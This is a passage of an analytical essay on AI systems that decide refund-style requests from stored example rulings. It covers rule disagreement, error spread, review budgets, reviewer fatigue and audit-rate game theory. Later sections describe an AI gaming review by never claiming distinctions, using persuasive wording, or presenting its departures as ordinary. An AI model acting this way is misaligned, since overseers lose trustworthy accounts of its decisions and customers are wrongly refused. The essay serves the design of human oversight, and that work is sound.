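For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. The figure exceeded 85% for two rules, one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" and the other requiring it to clearly recognise a right to equality. Most conversations presumably have little to do with either subject. A judge may have had to decide, for example, whether a recipe shows a desire for humanity's benefit, so some of the disagreement is probably about whether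 a rule applies rather than what it means.

One remedy is to keep the rule as it is and tell the judges how to interpret it. He et al. adapted 12 interpretive strategies from legal practice, including a narrow reading that keeps to the text and a broad one that follows its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy. But the best strategy depended on the rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 strategies removed more disagreement than it created.

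### The rule-refinement loop

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues had a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule under all 12 strategies, as if it were 12 different readers. They chose the five rules on which these readings disagreed most and collected conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, which means the 12 readings split 8–4 or more evenly.

A smaller model writes ten revisions of the rule based on three such conversations. The judge applies each revision to a separate set of difficult conversations, and the revision with the lowest average entropy goes into the next round. The loop stops after ten rounds, or sooner if a round lowers the average entropy by less than 0.01.

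In a second version, He and colleagues trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning. Agreement among the readings made up 80% of the reward, and similarity to the original wording made up 20%. The table summarises the best revisions that also passed a human check of their meaning, and shows average entropy over the 5,000 conversations.

| Original: the response must… | Revision: the response must… | Before | After |
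|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
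| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements. With 12 readings, the smallest possible split is 11 to 1, which has an entropy of 0.41. An average of 0.027 therefore means the readings differed in at most about 7% of conversations.

Seven people judged whether each revision substantially changed the rule's meaning. The model trained on all five rules passed every time, but the untrained loop did not pass. It had turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement for at least one "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". The loop evidently fitted the rule to its sample conversations, and He and colleagues conclude that people need to review the result.

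### Does less disagreement mean a better rule?

Revising a rule can make it less demanding. A response about tax returns that never mentions torture clearly complies with a rule against promoting torture, but whether it "discourages and opposes" torture is arguable. The revision removes that ambiguity by replacing a duty to oppose torture with a ban on promoting it. Most of the seven people thought the revision kept the original meaning, but that seems too generous, because a neutral answer to a question about torture might break the old rule and satisfy the new one.

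The shop could eliminate disagreement just as easily with a policy of "no refunds after 2 hours, whatever the reason", but then the customer who lost an advertised mode would get nothing. The shop left such requests to discretion because it couldn't foresee them all. He et al. accept that reasonable decision-makers sometimes value ambiguity, and that their method doesn't guarantee a rule that matches its author's intent.

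The results also come from one model that followed 12 instructions, which may be a poor substitute for 12 readers. Different models can disagree about a rule that one model applies consistently. When Qwen2.5-32B applied the equality rule under different strategies, entropy peaked at 0.029, the lowest peak of any rule. But when five different models applied that rule, they did not all agree in more than 85% of conversations.

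Entropy is therefore less useful for choosing replacement rules than for finding rules that need attention, a use that the stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec also suggests. To choose a replacement, the people revising the guidance also need correct answers to compare the models' votes against, and past rulings on contested cases can supply them. They should prefer the wording that leads different models to reproduce those rulings, even if another wording produces more unanimous votes.

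### How one wrong ruling spreads

A ruling in the example store can change later decisions even when the written policy stays the same. The shop's refund request is adapted from a case that Yao and colleagues used to measure this effect. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the policy, the request and three nearly identical past requests, all recorded as denied. The model denied the refund in all six attempts. When they changed only the three recorded decisions to approvals, it approved the refund in all six.

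The full experiment used paraphrases of nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules and Apple's warranty. It covered 65 close calls, which were requests that DeepSeek had approved in some of four attempts and denied in others. For each request, one researcher wrote three near-copies with facts that supported approval and three with facts that supported denial. The table gives the percentage of requests that DeepSeek approved.

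| Decisions recorded on the past cases | Facts support approval | Facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None shown | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| All denied | 5.6 | 28.7 |

Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from denials to approvals raised approval by an average of 41.7 points. But when the model saw no recorded decisions, past cases whose facts supported approval lowered approval by 26.2 points compared with cases whose facts supported denial. A customer who has played for 3 hours may look less deserving next to three customers who had played for less than 2 hours.

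This second effect was about as large for requests that human annotators would have approved (24.6 points) as for those they would have denied (23.3), so it did more than correct overgenerous decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects on the same policies, at 32.7 and 21.0 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 was tested only on invented policies and only for the effect of recorded decisions, which was 30.9 points.

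DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests without any past cases, but only 44.1% with three correctly recorded approvals. A shop that stores easy approvals to encourage generosity could therefore make its AI stricter. The contested case is probably a better example than an easy one, because its facts won't make the next close call look weak by comparison, but the shop should test this before relying on it.

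A wrong ruling mainly affects requests that closely resemble the one it decided. When Yao and colleagues replaced past cases that were near-copies of the request with near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, with a margin of error that extended to zero. The effect of the facts remained, at 22.3 points. Results for requests that weren't close calls also changed little, by 4 points, although that test used only past cases written for other requests.

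That helps little when 200 of a shop's customers complain about the same update, because their requests are nearly identical. A wrong ruling on the first request starts as one of the three examples the AI sees. But if the shop stores every decision that follows from it, the AI may soon see three wrong examples when it handles later requests. With an effect of 42 percentage points, these would change about 42 of every 100 close calls.

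### Rechecking stored decisions

Yao and colleagues also tested what happens when some stored decisions are wrong. They built a store of 468 past cases under invented policies and reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions, chosen either at random or from the cases that the search software ranked highest. DeepSeek then decided 34 close calls, seeing the three best matches from the store for each. The table shows how many points its decisions moved toward the false records, compared with a correct store.

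| What DeepSeek used | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work out each one again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Stored decisions, with a majority vote over four attempts | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| Facts without decisions | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Decisions rechecked by a model (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |

Which decisions are wrong matters more than how many. Reversing 10% of the recorded decisions, again among the top-ranked cases, moved DeepSeek's decisions by 53.3 points. With 25% reversed, false approvals and false denials appeared together more often and partly cancelled each other out. A majority vote didn't help, because every attempt relied on the same false records.

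In the last row, a second model decided each retrieved case from its facts, without seeing the stored decision, and its answer replaced the record. This removed most of the deviation. But rechecking missed the goal Yao and colleagues had set in advance, which was to remove at least 70% of the shift under random errors. By their chosen measure, the four versions removed an estimated 31% to 50%, and the data were also consistent with no improvement.

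The two measures differ because the chosen one also counted the rechecking model's own mistakes. When the store contained no errors, decisions with rechecking differed from those without it 21.6% to 30.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% by chance. The increase over chance was statistically clear for only one of the four versions. The test was small, and DeepSeek had confirmed many of the correct decisions, which may have favoured it as a rechecker.

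Rechecking works better for clerical errors than for contested cases. The panel was called on because the policy didn't settle the matter, so a model that reads only the policy and the facts may well deny the refund the panel granted. If the model's answer replaced the record, it would reverse the panel's decision without anyone noticing. The shop should use such a model to flag doubtful records and let a person decide what to do with them.

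### Removing a ruling and its effects

Even after the shop deletes a wrong ruling, the decisions based on it remain. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls the resulting problem error reproduction. An AI agent acts on a faulty rule it has stored, and its memory keeps a record of those actions. If someone deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from that record.

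They suggest that an agent keep its raw records but, after each task, discard any advice it derived from them. They compared this method with seven others in simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, using three models. It had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of task type and model. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on the household tasks, it succeeded 96.0% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a memory of derived rules and 84.4% for raw records alone. Part of the gain may come from another feature, which selects how to use the records for each task. Wang and colleagues found links between old and new faulty rules, but they say only that these links are consistent with errors being reproduced.

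The shop can't discard its guidance after every request, because customers and reviewers need rulings that last. But it can require approval before the AI's decisions become guidance. It can also trace the effects of a withdrawn ruling, since each log entry lists the examples the AI retrieved. If 40 refunds relied on the ruling, staff should review all 40 and remove any that have become examples themselves.

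### Growing the example store or pruning it

A larger store of past cases is more likely to contain a close match, but it also gives errors more chances to spread. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested several memory management policies on three agents, which answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 or 180 past cases. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

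| What the store kept | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original cases | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every new case | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Cases that a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, minus cases with poor results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Cases with correct outcomes | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, minus cases with poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

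Keeping every case gave worse results than adding none, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. Strict selection worked best, and deleting cases that had led to poor results improved performance further. But when the same fallible model chose which cases to add and delete, deletion hurt two of the three agents, apparently because the model sometimes removed good examples. Xiong and colleagues call the strict policy human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing each answer with the correct one, so real reviewers would make more mistakes. Most of the experiments also used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models.

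The store of cases can be small. When Xiong and colleagues also deleted cases that the health-records agent rarely retrieved, the agent kept 248 cases instead of 1,012 and scored 42.9%, slightly better than with either form of selection alone.

The shop should make exceptions if it copies this last step. Frequent use is a reasonable sign of value when cases are interchangeable, but a ruling on a rare, dangerous request may go unused for a year and still be the only protection when that request arrives. Examples about serious harm should stay until someone decides to remove them. The shop can safely prune duplicates. If it stored all 200 refunds for the removed mode, they could fill the search results and hide the example about banned players. One ruling with a recorded reason would be enough, and the other refunds can stay in the log.

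### Who may overrule an example

Overruling a precedent, unlike distinguishing it, ends its authority, and only some courts have the power to do so. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* treats a case as overruled when a court with that power later decides a relevant case the other way. If a court without that power goes against a binding precedent, its decision is *per incuriam*, meaning made in disregard of binding law, and the precedent still binds.

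An example store needs the same distinction. Suppose the AI refunds a customer although a binding example requires a denial and no difference justifies the refund. If the software treats the latest decision as the current rule, the AI's mistake overrules the panel. The software should instead mark the refund as a decision without authority and leave the example in force. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) examines when the rank of courts and the order of decisions can settle a conflict between binding precedents. For the shop, rank should come first, and the date should matter only between decisions of equal rank.

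The powers could be divided as follows.

| Who | Power over an example |
|---|---|
| The AI | Distinguish it for a stated reason, or propose a change |
| First reviewer | Reject the distinction, or flag the example as doubtful |
| One human reviewer | Decide the request at hand, or suspend a dangerous example until a panel meets |
| Panel | Overrule decisions by single reviewers and earlier panels |
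| Guidance authors | Rewrite or withdraw any example or rule |

The AI can't be bound by its past decisions if it has the power to overrule them, a point made about courts in the same work on legal logic. The panel faces a milder version of this problem. It needs to be able to correct its mistakes, but if it reverses itself whenever its membership changes, nobody can rely on its rulings for guidance. The shop could require a larger majority to overrule an earlier panel than to decide a new question.

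When the panel overrules an example, the shop also has to decide what to do about customers it has already turned away. If the AI refused 140 people before the panel ruled in favour of refunds, it seems fair to reopen their requests. The log of departures omits denials like these, so staff will have to search all the shop's requests for complaints about the update.

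## What review costs

One person could probably handle every contested refund at the video game shop. Costs become a serious constraint when an AI handles far more requests, so the illustrative budget below is for a company that receives a million a day. Most of its figures are assumptions.

### A staffing budget

Suppose the AI claims a distinction in 1% of requests, or 10,000 a day. The first reviewer flags 1,350 of these if it performs as in the earlier calculation. If a person needs 6 minutes to review each flagged claim, the work takes 135 hours a day, which requires about 23 people working 6 hours each. Requests also arrive at weekends, so the company would need about 32 employees to have 23 on duty every day.

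Ten panels of nine people, meeting for an hour each, add 90 person-hours. The ten cases they review then take up 40% of all the reviewing time, which helps explain why courts rarely sit en banc.

| Assumption changed | Person-hours a day |
|---|---|
| None | 225 |
| A flagged claim takes 2 hours instead of 6 minutes | 2,790 |
| The AI claims a distinction in 5% of requests instead of 1% | 765 |
| The company convenes 20 panels instead of 10 | 315 |
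| A second model checks the flags and leaves 450 of them | 135 |

Doubling either the minutes per case or the share of requests with a claimed distinction adds 135 hours. But the estimate of minutes per case could be wrong by a much larger factor, judging by what professional reviewers charge.

### What outside reviewers charge

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with an online platform to a certified independent body, largely at the platform's expense. According to the Czech regulator CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, the body's fees may not exceed its costs, so the fees give some idea of what review costs.

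ADR Center's *Service Fees* sets a price of €500 for a basic case, which involves one user, one piece of content, no new issues and up to 2 hours of professional work. The fee is €250 if the platform reverses its decision first or the parties settle, and a complex case costs at most €1,500. ADR Center based these prices on roughly its first 350 cases.

Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, is cheaper. When the centre launched, The European Correspondent's *You can now challenge content moderation on social media* reported that platforms would pay €100 per dispute, whatever the outcome.

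Six minutes of a reviewer's time at $48 an hour costs $4.80. Part of the gap arises because an outside body has to check whether it may hear the dispute, get the content from the platform and write a decision for people it has never dealt with. The company's reviewer starts with the request, the examples and a narrow question. Still, a contested distinction often raises a new issue, which would take it out of ADR Center's basic category. Six minutes may be enough to check whether a ban explains an old denial, but it's very little time to decide what a policy means. At 2 hours a case, the company would need 450 people on duty for the flagged claims alone, so it should time some real cases before it hires anyone.

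### From hours to a daily bill

The next table uses the same 6 minutes and adds the costs that a staffing plan leaves out. It assumes that each claim concerns a $30 refund and that people decide flagged claims correctly 90% of the time.

| Cost | How it arises | Dollars a day |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10,000 checks by a model at 2 cents each | 200 |
| Reviewers | 135 hours at $48 | 6,480 |
| Panels | 90 hours at $48 | 4,320 |
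| Delay | 1,350 customers wait a day, at $4 each | 5,400 |
| Wrong reversals | People reject 95 sound claims worth $30 each | 2,850 |
| Total | | 19,250 |

Computation is cheap here because the model reads only the claims. Reading all million requests to look for departures the AI hadn't reported would cost $20,000 a day, more than everything in the table.

Delay costs almost as much as the reviewers, and 950 of the 1,350 customers who wait have sound claims. If only 20 of the 23 reviewers turn up each day, the backlog grows by 150 cases a day and exceeds three days' work after four weeks. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for the year to March 2026 gives an average of 65 days per decision, across more than 10,200 decisions. The centre may temporarily cap the number of disputes it accepts if it can't keep up, according to the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *Information Note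 re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025). Users can then turn to another certified body, but the company's customers have no such alternative.

Reviewers catch 360 of the 400 unfounded claims among the flags, which saves $10,800 at $30 per refund. Even without the panels, review costs more than that and would break even only if each mistake cost about $46.

The second model from the staffing table changes this result. With 450 flags, reviewers' time and delay would cost about $4,000 and the checks would save about $11,000, if the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode also hold for claimed distinctions.

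The loss of privacy is harder to measure. At 1,350 a day, staff would read nearly half a million customer conversations a year, and in medicine the details that justify a distinction are often the most sensitive. But withholding details can leave reviewers without the context they need. ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by the European dispute bodies, gives the example of a reported comment that makes sense only alongside the thread and the video it responds to. Platforms tend to share only the disputed item, citing uncertainty about data protection law, but the dispute bodies argue that the law allows platforms to share more.

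In 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe received no content and ruled for the user by default. Privacy was one reason, but some platforms also reported that they couldn't find the content. A reviewer who can't see the conversation can't judge whether the request differs from the AI's guiding examples, so the company does better to remove names than context.

### Shavell's argument for appeals

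Courts keep the cost of review down by leaving the losing party to request it. The economist Steven Shavell explained why this works in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). A legal system could reduce mistakes by making every trial more careful, but it would pay for the extra care in every case. Losing parties often have some idea whether the court made a mistake, and those with good reason to think it did have the most to gain from an appeal. If they choose which cases to appeal, the higher court hears only a fraction of cases, and mistakes are more common in those than in the rest.

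Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, added a screening stage, in which the higher court first decides whether to hear the appeal. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, screening costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. Screening shows that the chance of reversal is either 90% or 10%, and only the promising cases continue. Let *q* be the chance of reversal before screening. A case then turns out to be promising with probability (*q* − 0.1) / 0.8, and a full appeal in a promising case gains 0.9 × $250,000 − $100,000 = $125,000. The net value of screening is therefore

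$125,000 × (*q* − 0.1) / 0.8 − $20,000,

while the net value of going straight to a full appeal is

$250,000 × *q* − $100,000.

With these numbers, a case isn't worth reviewing at all if *q* is below about 23%. Between 23% and about 69%, screening is best, and above that the court should hear the appeal directly.

The company can reason in the same way. An unscreened claim has a 5% chance of being unfounded, so having a person check it saves at most $1.50 on average and costs $8.80 in time and delay. After the model flags a claim, the chance is about 30% and the expected saving is $8.89, which barely covers the cost. But if a school asks for a $7,500 refund, even a 5% chance makes the expected saving $375, so the claim can go straight to a person.

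Shavell points out that losing parties tend to appeal too often because they pay neither the court's expenses nor the other side's. About three-quarters of US appeals failed when he wrote. Losing parties may also gain little from a ruling that would help everyone else by making new law. One remedy he discusses is a payment that depends on the result. Appeals Centre Europe announced such a fee at its launch, charging users €5 and refunding it if they won, but submitting a dispute is now free.

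### Who knows about the mistake?

The European disputes offer some support for Shavell's argument. When Appeals Centre Europe could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to the platforms' overall error rate, but it suggests users who complain are good at finding mistakes.

Some mistakes don't need a reviewer. User Rights, a German dispute body, first sends the complaint to the platform. Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms reversed their decisions at that point in 35.8% of completed cases. But User Rights also had to reject 4,281 of its 8,749 cases as inadmissible, so intake takes time too.

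The argument applies poorly to an AI's claimed distinctions. A losing party appeals because it thinks the decision was wrong, but customers don't appeal refunds they didn't deserve. The AI does flag its own case when it claims a distinction, though it does so because it judges the distinction to be sound. Its claims are therefore a much weaker sign of error than an appeal, and in this budget only 5% of them are unfounded.

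When the AI refuses a request, the customer has a reason to object but may not know about the three denials that served as guiding examples, and without knowing about them can't explain why their request is different. The company can provide that information in the refusal: "We don't usually give refunds after 2 hours of play. If something about the game has changed since you bought it, please tell us." The AI could then reconsider with almost no extra work, as the platforms do with User Rights.

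Someone else has to report unfounded refunds, preferably a person who knows the examples and bears the loss. Campaign groups do something similar for harmful posts that no particular person has an interest in reporting. Three of these groups sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 1,000 disputes that it could review, and it sided with the groups in 68% of them. In a company, the finance team might report unfounded refunds if it could search the log.

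### What volume does to reviewers

The budget holds only if a reviewer gives the last case of the day the same attention as the first, which seems unlikely. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode. By August 2026, the figure was 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Plans are larger and less frequent decisions, which may be why people read them. Anthropic's test with planted commands is better evidence of fatigue, because people caught fewer of them as the session went on.

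People may also stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

It also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the controlled test because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The sample also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, so privacy limited the evidence here too.

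Controlled studies of people who check AI advice find a milder problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and West Point cadets in 3.9%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If the company's software lets reviewers approve a claim with one click but requires them to write a paragraph to reject it, they will probably approve more claims than they should.

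*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. So staff who know the games and care about the result may well do better than Anthropic's testers.

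Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how reviewer fatigue would affect an AI agent's approval system. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Escalating more actions helps at first and then does harm. With *C* at 25, the system let through 42% of dangerous actions when it escalated 64% of all actions, and 57% when it escalated everything.

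This result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and no one has fitted the curve to real reviewers. It is still useful for testing the budget. Each of the company's reviewers handles 60 flagged claims a day, and with *C* at 25 they would catch an average of 79% of the unfounded ones. If twice as many people worked half a day each, they would catch 99% in the same total hours.

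Real reviewers may tire sooner or later than that, so the company has to measure when its own do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and putting known errors into the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. If these tests made up 5% of the queue, reviewing them would take about 7 hours a day. When the load exceeds the maximum, the framework's options are to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers, and they don't include letting people work faster.

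### Errors caught per hour

The table compares several ways the company could use its 135 hours, both if reviewers never tire and if they tire as in Turan's model, with *C* at 25. For simplicity, it treats fatigue as the only reason reviewers miss anything.

| What people review | Hours | Unfounded claims caught, no fatigue | Caught, with fatigue | Per hour, with fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 claims, 49 seconds each | 135 | 500 | 140 | 1.0 |
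| 1,350 claims above the first reviewer's risk threshold | 135 | 400 | 316 | 2.3 |
| 450 claims that a second model also flags | 45 | 415 | 328 | 7.3 |
| 1,350 claims chosen at random | 135 | 68 | 53 | 0.4 |

Full review looks best only if reviewers never tire and can judge a distinction in 49 seconds. If they spent 6 minutes on each claim, full review would take 1,000 hours and catch no more per hour than a random audit. The third row again uses auto mode's error rates. It catches slightly more than the second row because auto mode's first stage has a lower miss rate than the first stage in the budget.

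A random audit catches the fewest errors, but unlike reviewing only cases above a threshold, it can show how many unfounded claims the first reviewer passed. It is better judged by how precisely it measures the error rate than by how many errors it finds.

Errors per hour is also a poor measure when some errors cost far more than others. Suppose 100 of the day's claims concern orders worth $1,500 each. Reviewing them all takes 10 hours and finds about five unfounded claims, or one every 2 hours. But that review saves $7,500, or $750 an hour, while reviewing the $30 claims in the second row saves about $70 an hour.

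A sensible plan would combine these methods. The company could spend 12 minutes on each of the 450 flagged claims (90 hours), review the 100 large orders (10 hours) and read 300 random responses (30 hours). This fits within the 135 hours and gives each of the 23 reviewers fewer than 40 cases a day.

### When good distinctions become too much trouble

None of these figures includes the distinctions that the AI stops drawing because of review. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the possibility of appeal improves decisions even when nobody appeals, because judges can foresee which decisions would be appealed and avoid making them. This is a benefit in his theory because the decisions that attract appeals are the ones that stray too far from what is best for society.

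Any distinction the AI claims, sound or not, triggers review, so the easiest way to avoid review is to follow the stored denial every time. A language model could learn to do this without disliking review. If its developer counts every flag against it in training, 950 of the 1,350 daily penalties fall on sound claims, while a wrongful denial that follows the examples carries no penalty. Training would then favour a model that makes fewer distinctions of any kind.

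The benefit of review would disappear if the AI dropped just 3% of its 9,500 sound distinctions. When people decide flagged claims correctly 90% of the time, they stop 360 unfounded claims and wrongly reject 95 sound ones, which leaves 265 fewer mistakes a day. The dropped distinctions would add 285 mistakes, and these would be harder to notice because each customer would receive the usual denial.

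No one seems to have measured this effect in an AI that follows guiding examples. The nearest evidence is the test on unemployment claims, where telling GPT 5.2 to withhold doubtful decisions made it too cautious in clear cases.

The company can reduce the risk by making a good distinction easy to defend. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. In training, the company should penalise only claims that a person has read and rejected, and it should reward claims that a person upholds as much as it rewards any other correct answer.

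The company should also track how often the AI claims a distinction. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.7% after review begins, and customers are asking for the same things as before, the AI may have become more accurate, or it may have stopped making some valid claims. The company can check by rerunning old requests where a panel upheld the distinction and counting how many the AI now refuses.

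## Whether review can be gamed

Gaming review means trying to get past it rather than trying to get the answer right. An AI that never claims a distinction, so that no one checks its work, is gaming review. If training rewards an AI whenever a claim passes review, it rewards anything that helps claims pass, and persuasive wording may help as much as a sound reason. Training may also favour an AI that describes its departures as ordinary applications of the examples. The AI can learn to do these things without planning to, because training strengthens any habit that earned a reward, such as exaggerating small differences.

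People can game the process too. A customer may invent a fact that makes the request look different, and a reviewer who wants to finish early may approve everything. The company may keep a log for show and never read it.

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains an AI while reviewers check the distinctions it claims. But researchers have studied similar incentives among judges and doctors, and the basic trade-off is easy to calculate.

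### When an unfounded claim pays

Suppose an unfounded claim earns the AI a gain *g* if it gets through and costs it a penalty *P* if a reviewer catches it. Reviewers audit a share *a* of all claims and detect a share *d* of the unfounded ones they audit, so they catch an unfounded claim with probability *ad*. On average, the claim is worth

(1 − *ad*) × *g* − *ad* × *P*

to the AI. It doesn't pay when

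*ad* > *g* / (*g* + *P*).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the right-hand side is 1/5. If reviewers detect half of the unfounded claims they audit, an unfounded claim breaks even when they audit 40% of all claims and loses on average when they audit more. For the company with 10,000 claims a day, 40% is 4,000 audits. At 6 minutes each, they take 400 hours, about three times the 135 hours in its budget.

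Reviewers could audit fewer claims if they were better at detecting unfounded ones. If they caught 80% of the unfounded claims they read, they would need to audit only 25% of claims. With a penalty of 19, they would need to audit only 10%, even at 50% detection, but a severe penalty that the model seldom encounters is probably a poor training signal.

A first reviewer that reads every claim should catch many more unfounded ones. The company's budget assumes that this reviewer flags 80% of unfounded claims and that people confirm 90% of those flags, so together they would catch 72%, far more than the 20% required. But this assumes that the AI's claims stay the same. Training that rewards claims for passing review can lower the detection rate, because it favours whatever the first reviewer tends to accept. If the overall rate fell below 20%, the AI would again benefit from making unfounded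 claims, even though the company was still reviewing every claim.

### How the same penalty discourages sound claims

Reviewers also reject some sound claims. If they wrongly reject a share *e* of the sound claims they audit, a sound claim stops paying when

*ae* > *g* / (*g* + *P*).

The right-hand side is unchanged, so the penalty deters unfounded claims without deterring sound ones only if *g* / (*g* + *P*) lies between *ae* and *ad*. With 40% of claims audited and 10% of sound ones wrongly rejected, *ae* is 4%, and a sound claim with a gain of 1 is still worth making. But if training gives the AI only 0.1 for a sound distinction, *g* / (*g* + *P*) falls to 2.4%, below *ae*, and the AI does better to follow the example even when it is certain the example doesn't fit.

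The AI will often be unsure whether a distinction is sound. The table shows how likely it must be that the distinction is sound before the AI can expect to gain by claiming it. It assumes a gain of 1, a penalty of 4, a 50% chance that review detects an unsound claim, and a 10% chance that it wrongly rejects a sound one.

| Share of claims audited | Claim pays if the chance that it is sound exceeds |
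|---|---|
| 40% | 0% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 100% | 75% |

Auditing 40% of claims deters only those the AI knows to be unfounded. For a $30 refund, a wrong approval and a wrong denial are about equally bad, so the AI should claim a distinction when it is more likely than not to be sound. The best audit rate is therefore about two-thirds. If reviewers audited every claim, the AI would stop claiming distinctions it considered 70% likely to be sound, and most of those customers would get the wrong answer.

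A company that audits more should therefore reduce the penalty. When the first reviewer and people together catch 72% of unfounded claims and wrongly reject 1% of sound ones, a penalty of about 1.7 puts the cutoff at 50%. A penalty of 4 would raise it to 73%.

### How a higher court chooses what to audit

The US Supreme Court also has to decide which cases are worth checking. *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) models this choice as a game between a higher court and a lower one. The case concerns whether to admit evidence from a police search, and each court has its own view of how intrusive a search can be before the evidence must be excluded. The lower court knows all the facts. Unless it does the extra work of a full review, the higher court sees only the lower court's decision and the obvious facts, such as whether the police searched a home.

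Suppose the lower court is more liberal, and the search falls in the range where the two courts disagree. If the lower court complies with the higher court's view, it loses 1, because it considers the result wrong. If it rules its own way and the higher court reviews the case, it loses the same 1 plus an extra cost of reversal, ε. With a probability of review *r*, it complies only if

*r* > 1 / (1 + ε).

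This is the deterrence condition again, with a gain of 1, a penalty of ε and certain detection. In Cameron and colleagues' example, ε is one half, so the higher court must review two-thirds of the doubtful decisions.

The higher court doesn't need to review decisions that go against the lower court's leaning. If a liberal lower court admits the evidence, a conservative higher court would admit it too. Cameron and colleagues compare this to Nixon's visit to China, which was convincing because he was a known opponent of communism. A company whose AI leans towards pleasing customers could similarly review claims less closely when they led the AI to refuse someone. This works only for mistakes that the leaning causes, since an AI can misread the update notes in either direction.

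If the model is right, review also won't eliminate defiance. The higher court has a reason to review a type of decision only if enough of those decisions are wrong to justify the cost, so defiance settles at the level where a review just pays for itself. If the company decided case by case whether to spend $8.80 checking a $30 refund, 29% of a given type of claim could be unfounded before it had a reason to check. It can do better by fixing an audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when it finds very few unfounded claims.

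Cameron and colleagues tested the model on 273 search cases that losing parties appealed to the Supreme Court from 1972 to 1986, when the Court was more conservative than most appeals courts. The Court took about 7% of such cases. If the lower court had admitted the evidence, the estimated chance of review was close to zero, except for the most intrusive searches, where it reached about 15%. If a liberal judge had excluded the evidence, the chance was about 50%. If a more conservative judge had excluded it, the chance was also about 50% for a fairly mild search but about 18% for an intrusive one, though that drop wasn't quite statistically significant. The measure of each judge's ideology was crude, and the data cover only one area of law under one chief justice.

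The Supreme Court also appears to consider a court's record when choosing what to audit. Lindquist, Haire and Songer, in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals*, found that its audits depend partly on its recent dealings with each circuit and on how often that circuit's judges dissent or reverse. A company could similarly audit a new model version more heavily until that version had a record. But choosing cases well may not be enough. Lax (2003), in *Certiorari and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, argues that even a court free to choose its cases is limited in what it can achieve.

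### Decisions that face weaker review

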